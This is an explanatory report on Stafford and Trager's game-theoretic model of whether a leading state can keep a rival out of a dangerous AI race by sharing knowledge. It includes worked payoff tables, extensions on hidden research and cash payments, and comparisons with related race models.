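# Stafford and Trager's model of knowledge sharing in dangerous technology races

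## The proposed bargain and the rules of the game

In a technology race, rivals compete to reach a breakthrough that gives a lasting advantage to whoever gets there first. Such a race can be dangerous as well as wasteful, because whoever deploys the technology first keeps most of the benefit, while an accident can hurt everybody. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, stock-trading algorithms set off selling that briefly destroyed more than a trillion dollars of wealth, and the damage spread beyond the firms that ran them. A state that weighs only its own gains and losses will run risks that it would avoid if it also had to bear its rivals' share of the harm.

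In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager (2022) ask whether the leading state in a dangerous technology race can keep a rival out by sharing knowledge. They study two states pursuing powerful artificial intelligence (AI), one ahead (the leader) and one behind (the laggard). Under the proposed bargain, the laggard does no research, and the leader shares some of its discoveries while continuing alone towards the breakthrough. The idea comes from nuclear policy. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that those states keep their promise and assists civilian nuclear programmes.

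The paper is a draft. Its title page carries the date July 2022, the word "Preliminary" and a request not to cite or distribute it without permission, although the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research organisation where Stafford worked, posted it on its public website. Trager was then at the University of California, Los Angeles, and now co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. No later version seems to have come out. GovAI's catalogue page *International institutions and agreements* lists the paper as a "Journal Article" but names no journal. A list of Trager's publications on the website of the Belgian institute CERIS also names none for this paper, though it does for many of his others. The posted file lacks the online appendices with the full proofs and numerical methods, so readers can check the rules and the reasoning but cannot verify some of the results.

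### What the leader shares

"Knowledge" here includes technical designs, ways to operate a technology safely, and policies for managing its effects on society. A leader can share it by training another country's scientists, or merely by not imposing export controls. Because the leader has already tried out what it shares, Stafford and Trager assume that the laggard can use it without any risk of a failure. They define a failure as an accident or other unintended event that harms both states, whichever of them caused it.

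Stafford and Trager's model does not cover the sharing of AI safety research. They say they do not model investment in safety, so neither state can invest in being more careful or choose to go slower for safety's sake. The danger falls because only one state is researching and the laggard does not repeat the leader's mistakes. Stafford and Trager remark in a note that a leader without a competitor would feel less pressure to cut corners, but their mathematics does not depend on this. They took up the choice between speed and caution a few months later, in a separate model with Allan Dafoe, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). The phrase "sharing safety knowledge" comes from another of Trager's projects, in which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that policymakers might share such knowledge with the *leader* of a race, whereas the sharing in Stafford and Trager's model goes to the laggard.

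The model counts knowledge in whole units. Each state has a stock of basic AI knowledge, meaning ordinary discoveries in one area of AI, where each discovery builds directly on the one before. If the leader holds 12 units and the laggard 10, the gap (G) is 2. Stafford and Trager set aside the problem that real research does not come in units, but they suggest that an actual agreement could require the leader to hand over all research up to a certain date, or to disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

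### One period of the game

The game runs in periods, and the leader starts at least one unit ahead. At the start of each period, both states choose whether to research, with no option for partial effort. Research reduces a state's payoff by 1, and all other gains and losses in the model are measured relative to that amount.

A state that researches then makes a discovery with probability ν (nu), which adds one unit to its stock. It also causes a failure with probability ϕ (phi), and *both* states lose λ (lambda) from each failure. A discovery and a failure can happen in the same period. A failure can also happen without a discovery, because the formal rules attach the risk to research itself. This is slightly odd, since Stafford and Trager describe failures as what happens when somebody first deploys a prototype. One state's research thus imposes an expected loss of λϕ on each state per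 period, and if both research, each expects to lose 2λϕ.

Next, both states learn whether either has reached transformative AI (TAI). Stafford and Trager use the term loosely, for any breakthrough that changes the strategic situation between the two. TAI lies at a level of knowledge that nobody knows in advance. Each discovery beyond the most advanced existing knowledge has the same probability θ (theta) of being TAI, so a long run of progress without TAI does not make the next discovery any more likely to be it. The laggard has to match the leader's knowledge before one of its own discoveries can be TAI. If both states reach TAI in the same period, each wins with probability one half. Once one state has won, neither has any further moves.

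At the end of the period, the leading state chooses how many units to give the laggard, from none to the entire gap. The laggard starts the next period with its old stock plus anything it discovered or received.

### What a discovery is worth

Each state receives α/2 per period from a unit that both hold. If only the leader holds a unit, the leader receives α and the laggard nothing. With stocks A₁ for the leader and A₂ for the laggard, the leader receives αA₂/2 + α(A₁ − A₂) per period and the laggard αA₂/2. These add up to αA₁, which doesn't depend on A₂. Sharing a unit therefore adds nothing to the total benefit from basic AI and only moves half of the unit's value from the leader to the laggard. For the bargain to leave both sides better off, the gain has to come from the research that the laggard no longer pays for, the failures it no longer causes, or the contest for TAI that no longer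 takes place.

In every later period, the winner gains τ (tau) from TAI and the loser loses κ (kappa). Both states also keep receiving payoffs from their basic knowledge forever. The discount factor δ (delta) measures how much a payoff next period counts compared with the same payoff now.

Stafford and Trager illustrate one of their results with the following values, which they chose to show the mechanism and did not estimate from data.

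| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ν | Chance that a period of research yields a discovery | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a discovery at the frontier is TAI | 0.1 |
| λϕ | Expected failure cost to each state from one state's research | 0.25 |
| α | Total benefit per period from one unit of basic AI knowledge | 0.9 |
| τ | Winner's gain from TAI, per period | 1 |
| κ | Loser's loss from TAI, per period | 4 |
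| δ | Weight of a payoff one period later | 0.95 |

A leader with 12 units receives 10 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.9 = 6.3 per period, before any costs, and a laggard with 10 units receives 4.5. The leader then researches and discovers a thirteenth unit, which is not TAI. If it shares nothing, its income rises to 7.2 and the laggard's stays at 4.5. If it shares the eleventh unit, which it already had but the laggard did not, the leader receives 6.75 and the laggard 4.95, so each receives 0.45 more than before the discovery.

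A leader that shares one unit gives up 0.45 in every period from the next one onwards, which is worth 0.45 × 0.95/0.05 = 8.55 today. This assumes that the laggard would never have discovered the unit alone. The difference between winning and losing TAI is τ + κ = 5 per period, or 95 today, about eleven times as much.

### Two kinds of race, and a way to avoid them

Game theorists predict what the two states will do by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither state can do better by changing only its own. If each state ignores the other's past behavior, the usual result is a race. In a perpetual race, both states research until one of them finds TAI, however far behind the other falls. In a limited race, the laggard gives up for good once the gap reaches a certain size, and the leader continues alone. Because discoveries come at random, a laggard that stays in the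 race always has some chance of overtaking. For some parameter values, there is also an equilibrium in which neither state ever researches.

The sharing bargain is a different equilibrium of the same game. The laggard never researches. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, so stocks of 12 and 10 become 13 and 11, then 14 and 12, and the gap stays the same. The leader shares nothing when it makes the last discovery and reaches TAI.

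Each state's stock grows by ν units per period on average (0.4 in the example), whether the states accept the bargain or both research in a race. Under the bargain, though, only one state pays for research, and each expects to lose 0.25 per period to failures instead of 0.5. The leader is also certain to win. The laggard, however, accepts that it will eventually incur κ in every period, starting after 25 periods on average with the values above (1 divided by νθ). Until then, it receives a new unit every two and a half periods on average, without paying for it. Whether that is enough to keep it out of the race depends heavily on the size of the gap.

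No court or world government can enforce such a deal, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side must lose by breaking it. Stafford and Trager achieve this with a grim trigger, a strategy from the theory of repeated games. After a single breach by either side, sharing stops permanently and both states behave as they would in a race. The leader breaches the deal if it makes a discovery and shares nothing, and the laggard does so if it conducts any research.

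The threat is credible because once the deal collapses, the two states return to an equilibrium without cooperation, where each does the best it can given what the other does. A leader tempted to withhold a unit must weigh the extra income against a renewed contest for TAI and the failures that the laggard's research will cause. A laggard tempted to research must weigh a chance at TAI against the loss of all the units it would have received for nothing. Only the prospect of further units restrains the laggard, since nobody can take back the knowledge it already has. Because the leader has kept the laggard's stock growing, the laggard can still re-enter the race from the same distance as before, which deters the leader from breaking the deal. This argument assumes that each state can see what the other does, but Stafford and Trager later relax that assumption.

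### Why the game has to go on

The bargain could not work if the states met only once. At the end of the single period, the leader would share nothing, because it would lose α/2 per period for every unit it shared. The laggard would know this beforehand, so it would have no reason to hold back in return for a promise to share.

The textbook repeated game cannot show how the size of a lead helps or harms cooperation, because players face the same situation in every round and nobody can build up a lead. Stafford and Trager criticize several well-known models of arms races for this limitation. They name James Fearon's 2011 model as an exception because arms do accumulate in it, but Fearon concentrated on equilibria in which players react only to the present situation and never punish past conduct. Stafford and Trager regard their model as new because it combines random progress, growing stocks,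 choices in every period, accidents that hurt everyone, and the option to share. Economists had already studied sharing between rivals in *Optimal Technology Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of R&D* (2014), which examines when competing firms would license intermediate research steps to one another.

The best-known model of an AI race works differently. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give each team a fixed capability c and let it choose, once, a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking less care improves a team's chance of winning, but the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For two teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, with capabilities drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, their formulas give a one-half chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's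 capability, and two thirds if everybody knows both teams' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues mention sharing technologies or discoveries only as a way to reduce hostility, and they acknowledge in a note that one could model a dynamic process instead of going straight to the equilibrium.

Information makes the race more dangerous in the one-shot model, because teams that know exactly what they must do to beat a rival compete harder. In a repeated game it can help, since a state can punish a breach only if it notices it. Stafford and Trager add that nobody yet knows what TAI will require, which makes the precise calculations of the one-shot model less realistic for now. This is a fair point, but their model doesn't replace the older one, because its states never choose how careful to be. The race to the bottom on safety that worried Armstrong and colleagues therefore cannot occur in it.

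In a later model, the threat of future racing can enforce present restraint even without knowledge sharing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development at the frontier to give safety research time to catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether profit-seeking firms could slow down in this way without government intervention. The two firms in their model choose only how fast to advance, and both risk disaster whenever the more capable one gets ahead of what safety research can handle. The threat that both will race later can give each a reason to hold back now.

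## How the gap between leader and laggard decides whether the bargain holds

One might expect a large enough lead to end any race, since a rival with no hope of winning should stop trying. Economists found this pattern in patent races long before anybody modelled races for AI. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues studied two firms that can advance by one or two steps per period, where the faster pace costs more than twice as much. A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out, because even at full speed it would be behind in the next period. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), Kassab and Xie found in a laboratory experiment that players made the most effort on average when they were tied.

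In Stafford and Trager's model, every discovery brings some benefit from the next period on. A laggard may therefore find research worthwhile even if it will never catch up, in which case it will continue however large the lead is. A patent race differs because it offers no reward until somebody wins, so a firm that cannot win has no reason to continue.

Stafford and Trager name two patterns. In the Hopeless Laggard effect, a large enough gap prevents a race. In the Goldilocks effect, the states can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Which effect applies depends mainly on α, the total benefit per period from a unit of basic AI knowledge.

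### When a large enough lead prevents a race

Proposition 1, on the Hopeless Laggard effect, states that there is a threshold α\* for α. If and only if α is at most α\*, every gap above a certain size allows an equilibrium in which the laggard never researches. The laggard may stay out in return for knowledge or because it has given up.

The main text gives no formula for α\*, and the posted draft lacks the online appendix that contains the proof. The derivation below is therefore this report's own, and it uses only the payoffs in Stafford and Trager's paper.

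Take a laggard so far behind that its chance of reaching TAI first is practically zero. A period of research costs it 1, plus an expected λϕ from the failures it may cause. With probability ν it gains a unit that the leader already holds, which pays α/2 in every later period. The present value of such a unit is

B = (α/2) × δ/(1 − δ).

The laggard researches if νB exceeds 1 + λϕ, or in other words if

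α > 2(1 − δ)(1 + λϕ)/(δν).

Below this threshold, a distant laggard drops out even if the leader offers it nothing. With the example values from the previous section (δ = 0.95, ν = 0.4, λϕ = 0.25), the threshold is 0.33.

Above it, the laggard stays out only if the leader keeps sharing, so the question is whether a very distant leader would. Such a leader will win TAI with or without a bargain. Suppose it has just made a discovery and owes the laggard one unit. If it withholds the unit, it saves B but starts a race, which costs it something in two ways:

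- The laggard's research causes failures, which cost the leader λϕ per period.
- The laggard acquires knowledge slightly faster than it would have under the bargain. It discovers ν units per period on average, whereas the leader would have shared only ν(1 − θ), because it does not share when its discovery turns out to be TAI. The difference costs the leader νθB per period.

Both costs continue until the leader reaches TAI, which happens with probability νθ in each period. Counted from the next period and discounted, that amounts to δ/(1 − δ(1 − νθ)) periods. The leader therefore keeps the bargain if

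B ≤ (λϕ + νθB) × δ/(1 − δ(1 − νθ)).

Multiplying out the fraction puts the term δνθB on both sides, so it cancels. What remains is B(1 − δ) ≤ δλϕ, which is the same as

α ≤ 2λϕ.

A leader that withholds a unit of knowledge earns an extra α/2 per period until TAI arrives, by which time the laggard has, on average, made up the difference through its own research. Over the same time, the leader loses an extra λϕ per period from the laggard's failures. Because both last equally long, the leader only has to compare α/2 with λϕ, and the pace of discovery and the discount factor don't affect its decision. In the example, the threshold is 0.50.

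A distant laggard would accept the bargain at these values. It gives up only its chance of an additional unit in the period when the leader reaches TAI, which is worth νθB, or 0.34 per period when α is 0.9. In return, it saves 1.25 per period in research and failure costs.

Since either condition is enough to prevent a race at large gaps, α\* is the larger of the two thresholds.

Stafford and Trager plot the outcomes for very large gaps, with λϕ on one axis and α on the other. They set ν to 0.25, which makes the laggard's threshold 0.42(1 + λϕ) and leaves the leader's at 2λϕ. If λϕ is 0.5, for instance, the thresholds are 0.63 and 1.0, and the outcome depends on α as follows:

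| Benefit of a unit (α) | What a distant laggard does | What the leader does | Region in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.63 | Drops out in any case | Shares nothing | No race, no sharing |
| 0.63 to 1.0 | Would race, but accepts the bargain | Shares, to avoid the laggard's failures | No race, sharing |
| Above 1.0 | Races | Withholds | Race |

If λϕ is only 0.1, the thresholds are 0.46 and 0.20, and the middle region disappears. A distant laggard then either drops out on its own or races, because its failures do too little damage to make sharing worthwhile for the leader. The two thresholds cross where λϕ is about 0.27. They cross only if ν is greater than (1 − δ)/δ, about 0.05 here, which agrees with Stafford and Trager's remark that discoveries must come fast enough for the sharing region to exist.

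A very distant leader shares only if the laggard's research is dangerous enough. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar role for danger in their model of two firms that can slow down. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is an equilibrium; when it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both possible; and when it is high, only restraint survives. In Stafford and Trager's model, danger can make sharing possible but does not rule out racing. A perpetual race is also an equilibrium in the sharing region, because a laggard that expects no further units does best to research. Proposition 1 guarantees that a peaceful outcome exists, but not that the two states will settle on it.

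The region without sharing has a counterpart in the economics of licensing. In *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development*, a 2008 version of the article on licensing research steps mentioned earlier, Erkal and Minehart point out that sharing may cost a leading firm even more if its rival would otherwise have dropped out. Grossman and Shapiro (1985) show why in *Dynamic R&D Competition*. In their two-stage patent race, a licence for the first stage can stop a follower from dropping out, and both firms then work harder than when one was ahead. The licence brings the follower closer to the prize and leaves it free to compete, whereas under Stafford and Trager's bargain the laggard receives further units only as long as it does not compete.

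### When the gap must be neither too small nor too large

If α is above both thresholds and the gap is very large, the laggard always races and the leader always withholds knowledge. The states may still avoid a race if the gap is smaller, because a laggard close behind threatens something the leader values much more than a unit of basic AI knowledge. Stafford and Trager think the NPT negotiations took place at such a middling gap.

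Proposition 2 gives four conditions that together are sufficient for the Goldilocks effect:

- The probability of a discovery in each period (ν) is high enough.
- The benefit of a unit (α) lies in a middle range, which starts no lower than α\*.
- Each discovery has a small enough chance of being TAI (θ).
- The stakes, meaning the difference between winning and losing TAI (τ + κ), are large enough.

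If all four conditions hold, the sharing bargain is an equilibrium for some range of gaps, and a perpetual race occurs at any gap outside that range. The range may contain only one gap.

The condition on θ matters because the laggard benefits from the bargain only until TAI arrives. With θ at 0.1, the leader makes ten discoveries on average, the last of which is TAI, so the laggard can expect nine units. If θ were 0.5, it could expect only one. The middle range for α has an upper end because both sides have more reason to break the bargain when each unit is more valuable. The leader gains more by withholding a unit, and the laggard gains more by discovering one. As α rises, both states accept the bargain at fewer gaps, and eventually at none.

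This proposition has weaker support than the first. Stafford and Trager obtained it by combining the results behind Proposition 1 with numerical computations, and the main text does not say how high or low is "enough". It is best read as a pattern they found in computed cases, with a convincing explanation, rather than a theorem with known limits.

The example values satisfy the conditions. With α at 0.9, both thresholds (0.33 and 0.50) are well below the benefit of a unit, so a large gap cannot prevent a race.

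If the two states raced, a laggard one unit behind would win about 35% of the time. Each further unit multiplies its chance by roughly 0.7, so at gaps of 2 and 3 it would win about 24% and 17% of the time. The table below compares the present value of the bargain with that of a race for each state, excluding income from knowledge the states already hold. The figures are computed from the paper's payoffs and reproduce the pattern that Stafford and Trager plot. The laggard decides at the start of a period, and the leader decides just after making a discovery, when it has to share or withhold a unit.

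| Gap | Laggard: bargain | Laggard: racing | Leader: keeping the bargain | Leader: withholding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | +1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | The laggard races |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 | Both keep the bargain |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 | The leader withholds |

The size of the gap doesn't change what the bargain is worth to either state, because under the bargain the gap stays constant and the leader is certain to win. For the laggard, the units of knowledge it can expect are worth 35.0 today. The leader's failures take away 2.8 and the eventual loss of TAI takes away 34.5, which leaves −2.4. The free knowledge almost makes up for losing the race, so the laggard accepts only if racing would be worse. At a gap of 1, racing is better because a 35% chance of winning justifies the expense.

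By contrast, a larger gap makes the leader more tempted to withhold knowledge. It has less to fear from a race, so the value of withholding rises while the value of keeping the bargain does not. At a gap of 2, the leader still prefers the bargain, but by only 0.8, or about 3%. At a gap of 3, it prefers to withhold.

The bargain's failure at a gap of 3 is very wasteful. The leader gains about 0.5 by withholding, while the laggard loses about 16, because it misses the unit it was due and then has to race from four units behind. Another arrangement might leave both states better off, but in their main model Stafford and Trager consider only a schedule of one unit for each discovery, and assume a race wherever that schedule fails.

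The upper limit on the gap depends partly on that schedule. Suppose the leader is three units ahead and makes no discovery in the first period. It could still share one unit and start the bargain at a gap of 2. It would gain by doing so (26.8 against 26.0), because its choice is the same as in the middle row of the table, where the leader is also three units ahead after making a discovery. If it did make a discovery in the first period, it would be four units ahead and would prefer to withhold. Even so, a more flexible agreement might prevent some of the races that Proposition 2 predicts.

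Failing to agree at a middling gap may also be worse than the table suggests. A laggard in this model can only research or not research, at a fixed risk. In Stafford and Trager's later model with Dafoe, states choose how much risk to take, and a close race can be safer or more dangerous than a lopsided one. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners to have a chance of winning, and the shared risk *falls* if it catches up. They compare the laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cheating. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result for players in a game in which an unsafe move advances them by 1.5 steps and a safe one by 1 step, at an extra cost. If real laggards act like this, the gaps at which a bargain is possible may overlap with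 those at which a race would be most dangerous. A bargain would be more valuable at those gaps, but the option to cut corners would also make the laggard's alternative to it more attractive than in Stafford and Trager's model.

### Why higher stakes can make a bargain possible

The fourth condition of Proposition 2 is surprising because a bigger prize would seem to give everyone more reason to race. In the patent race modeled by Fudenberg and colleagues, a more valuable patent does make firms that are level compete hard for longer, mostly duplicating each other's work, though it makes no difference once one firm is two steps ahead.

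Stafford and Trager show the opposite by lowering the loser's loss, κ, from 4 to 1 and leaving everything else unchanged. The laggard now prefers the bargain even at a gap of 1, where the bargain is worth 23.5 to it and racing is worth 21.0. But the leader no longer keeps its side, because withholding is worth 27.9 to it at a gap of 1 and more at larger gaps, while keeping the bargain is worth 26.8. The states therefore cannot cooperate at any gap.

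The bargain is still worth 26.8 to the leader, because κ affects only a side that loses, and under the bargain the leader never does. In a race it might lose, so raising κ from 1 to 4 lowers the value of withholding from 27.9 to 23.7 at a gap of 1, and from 28.4 to 26.0 at a gap of 2. Both values fall below 26.8, so when the stakes are high the leader prefers the certainty of the bargain, even at a gap of 2.

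They also make the laggard harder to satisfy, because the bargain asks it to accept a certain loss. Higher stakes therefore raise the smallest gap that the laggard will accept as well as the largest gap at which the leader will share. The same calculation for other values of κ shows how the two limits move:

| Loser's loss per period (κ) | Smallest gap the laggard accepts | Largest gap at which the leader shares | Gaps at which the bargain holds |
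|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 1 | None |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |

Higher stakes can make cooperation harder at a given gap. Two states two units apart can agree if κ is 4 but not if it is 10, because the laggard would then rather race. A bargain made when TAI looked moderately important could therefore collapse if both states came to believe it would be decisive, even if the gap between them had not changed.

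In the row for 2.5, the bargain fails even though it works at a lower value of κ and at a higher one, because the model counts knowledge in whole units. At this value the laggard wants a gap a little larger than 1, the leader will share only if the gap is clearly smaller than 2, and there is no whole number in between. When the stakes are in a middle range, the bargain can hold at the smallest nonzero gap, one unit, as it does here when κ is 2. Stafford and Trager suspect that this is also an artefact of whole units, and that if knowledge grew continuously there might always be some range of gaps close to zero in which the laggard would refuse.

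## What changes with secrecy, cash payments or safer research

The basic model assumes that each state can see everything the other does and that the leader can offer only knowledge. Stafford and Trager relax these assumptions one at a time in three extensions. They worked out the results numerically, so they can show that a bargain is still possible in some cases and not in others, but they give no formula for when it is possible.

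### A laggard that researches in secret

In the Hidden Research extension, the laggard can accept the leader's knowledge and secretly do its own research. It cannot use what it finds without the leader noticing, so it gains nothing from a discovery until it goes public. The leader also finds out if the research causes a failure, and then ends the bargain. Stafford and Trager assume that secret research is as likely to cause a failure as open research, though they admit that small hidden tests would probably be less dangerous.

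Cheating is attractive because the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's units. If the research goes well, the laggard may overtake the leader, and if it goes badly, the laggard is no further behind than when the bargain began. Stafford and Trager found that at some parameter values the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader, foreseeing this, refuses to share at all. At other values the laggard does better by staying honest, so the bargain holds even though the leader cannot check. This happens if TAI is many periods away, or if failures are very likely or very harmful. Even a laggard that could never cause a failure, and so could never reveal its cheating, would sometimes choose not to pay for research because it gets the leader's older discoveries for free.

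The worked example does not pass this test easily. At a gap of 2, the bargain is worth −2.4 to the laggard and open racing −4.7. But a laggard that can hide its progress could instead research in secret until it is only one unit behind, then race openly. Racing at a gap of 1 is worth +1.7, and the laggard could also start earning from the unit it had hidden. By this report's own calculation, this plan is worth more to the laggard than honesty unless each period of research has more than about a 40% chance of causing a failure. The example specifies only λϕ, the expected failure cost, so the chance of failure could be above or below 40%.

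Stafford and Trager suggest that a little cheating might help. A laggard that would otherwise refuse the bargain may accept it if it can still do some research, and the leader may not mind if that research stays small. Large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that outsiders would probably notice.

### A leader that hides its discoveries

In the Hidden Discoveries extension, the laggard does not know when the leader makes a discovery, so it cannot demand one unit for each. Instead, the leader hands over one unit every K periods, regardless of what its research has produced. The bargain ends if the leader misses a delivery or the laggard does any research.

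Because discoveries come at random, the gap now drifts. In the worked example, the leader makes a discovery every 2.5 periods on average, but K, the number of periods between deliveries, has to be a whole number. If K is 3, the gap tends to widen. If K is 2, the leader gives units away faster than it discovers them and will eventually run out unless TAI comes first. A leader that starts two units ahead has about a 5% chance of discovering nothing in six periods, which would leave it with nothing for its third delivery.

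The laggard cannot tell a leader that has made no discovery from one that is withholding a discovery. It has to end the bargain after a missed delivery, because otherwise the leader could withhold discoveries and blame bad luck. Some bargains therefore collapse even though nobody has cheated. Stafford and Trager still find that the arrangement can be an equilibrium if the probability and benefit of a discovery are both in a middle range and each discovery has a low enough chance of being TAI.

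They also think this kind of secrecy may matter less in practice. A leader can usually hide a discovery only until it uses that discovery in products. The leader could still move closer to TAI unseen, but a laggard that accepts the bargain has already conceded TAI.

Stafford and Trager call the two extensions a strong test because one side has no way to monitor the other. This is slightly overstated for Hidden Research, where a failure exposes the laggard. Neither extension covers the case where both sides hide things at once, which seems more likely between rival states.

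### Why the leader cannot always just pay

Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close behind, so a leader might prefer to pay it money instead. The gap between them would then grow with every discovery, and an unexpected event would be less and less likely to bring the laggard back into the race. Stafford and Trager mention the similar option of letting the laggard use the technology through an online interface without learning how it works.

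A single large payment fails immediately, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments can also fail, for example when discoveries come quickly and the laggard would give up for good at a gap of 5 even without payment.

1. At a gap of 5, the leader stops paying, because the laggard will stay out anyway.
2. At a gap of 4, the laggard expects the payments to stop after the leader's next discovery, which is probably only a few periods away. By then it will be too far behind to race, so it races now.
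3. At a gap of 3, the leader expects the laggard to race after the next discovery, whatever it pays. Its money would buy only a short delay, so it stops paying.
4. At a gap of 2, the laggard expects the payments to stop and races. The same reasoning carries on down to the gap at which the two states started, so they never make the deal.

The leader can't save the deal by promising larger payments later, because it would have no reason to keep that promise once the gap had grown. But if discoveries are rare, even the final stage before the payments stop may be long enough that the laggard is content to wait.

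Sharing avoids the problem because it keeps the gap the same, so the laggard's threat to race stays as strong. Stafford and Trager find that sharing works and cash fails when discoveries come fast but TAI is far off. Fast discoveries end the cash payments sooner but don't change the gap under sharing, and when TAI is far off, the laggard can expect many more units of knowledge.

Stafford and Trager report that cash sometimes works where sharing doesn't. They don't describe such a case in the main text, but one arises in the worked example when the gap is very large. The figures here are this report's own and assume that the leader pays at the end of each period. A distant laggard never gives up, and its research lowers the leader's payoff by an average of 3.67 per period, of which 0.25 comes from failures and 3.42 from units that the leader no longer has to itself. The laggard gains only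 2.17 per period after its own costs, so any payment between about 2.3 and 3.5 per period would keep both sides in the deal.

Sharing would lower the leader's payoff by only about 3.1 per period on average, which is within that range, but the sharing bargain still fails at these gaps. The leader has to hand over a whole unit of knowledge, worth 8.55, at once, so it saves much more by breaking its word at that moment than it would by skipping one small instalment.

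### Restraint without any payment

The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* hold back without exchanging money or knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh let safety research advance at a fixed speed g, between 0 (a standstill) and 1 (the firms' own top speed). Firms that pace themselves stay level with safety research. If safety research is not too far behind the leading firm, that firm may wait while its rival catches up. Pacing closes the gap between the firms, which the sharing bargain would preserve, and neither firm has to concede the prize.

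Secrecy threatens this arrangement as well. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new models stay internal for a time L before its rival sees them. A firm can then switch to full speed unnoticed and build up a lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If g is one half and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months' work at full speed. Pacing can survive any lag when the danger is high, but only a short enough lag when it is moderate, and it fails even with a very short lag when the danger is low. The firms might therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress early, for instance to an outside evaluator such as the nonprofit METR.

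Faster detection does not always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examined two firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. If each learns only slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. With faster detection, each is tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If the firms are only moderately confident that their rival is rational, somewhat faster detection can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and only much faster detection restores it.

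These models are about observing a rival's actions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the one-shot model of Armstrong and colleagues, and finds that knowing a rival's capability can make a race either safer or more dangerous. The state with the better performance (capability minus safety) is no longer certain to win, and its chances depend on the "decisiveness" of the race, m. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if m is 1 and about 65% if m is 6.

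States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they learn they are close. At the values Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is higher. They expect races to be least decisive early on, when nobody knows what will work.

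Secrecy can also make a state fear, wrongly, that it is behind. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and American officials, who could not check, built their own quickly. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had 4 and the United States 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. They also think that sharing deals like those Stafford and Trager propose could keep a laggard out of the race once openness has shown that it is weak.

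That advice suits an early race better than a late one. The sharing bargain depends on inspections or some other way of watching the rival, which would also show each side how close the other is. If the bargain then broke down in a decisive race, the two states might cut more corners on safety than they would have without that information.

### When safer research breaks the bargain

In Stafford and Trager's model, the knowledge that the leader shares is safe to use, but it doesn't make anyone's later research less dangerous. Sharing knowledge that did might not leave both states better off, because people may take more risks when an activity becomes safer. This effect, known as risk compensation, appears in the companion model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe.

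In that model, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Stafford and colleagues vary the chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster each time a state deploys it. The table shows what happens between moderately hostile rivals when one starts ahead. The behavior in the table comes from their results, and the overall risks are this report's calculations from their rules.

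| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Both always deploy it | 17% |
| 18% | The laggard waits and the leader uses a weaker version, but both deploy the most powerful one if they draw level | 9% |
| 21% | Both wait, and use only a weaker version if they draw level | 4% |

A safety improvement that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% makes a disaster about four times as likely. The states' behavior changes at about 20% and 17%. Below 17%, any further improvement reduces the overall risk, because the states are already as bold as they can be.

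Making a dangerous technology safer is more likely to help when rival states are very hostile, because such states use it despite the danger. Friendlier rivals are more cautious, and safer technology can make them less careful, so an improvement has to be larger before it does any good. Even so, lower enmity never makes a disaster more likely in this model.

Stafford and colleagues conclude that it may sometimes be better to hold back small safety advances until they add up to a large one, or to make a weaker system safer so that states choose it over a more powerful one. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have not fielded for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough to use.

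A similar effect appears in the worked example of the sharing bargain, even though neither state can choose a bolder technology there. The calculation is also this report's own. It starts with the two states at a gap of 2, where the bargain holds, and lowers the expected loss from failure, λϕ, from 0.25 to 0.15 for both.

| | λϕ = 0.25 | λϕ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: keeping the bargain | 26.8 | 27.9 |
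| Leader: withholding | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| States that research | 1 | 2 |
| Expected harm to each state per period | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Safer research makes both the bargain and the race better for the leader, but the benefit is about twice as large in the race, where two states can cause failures instead of one. Once λϕ drops below about 0.17, the leader prefers to withhold its knowledge, and both states research. Each then expects more harm than before research became safer, unless λϕ falls below 0.125, half its original value.

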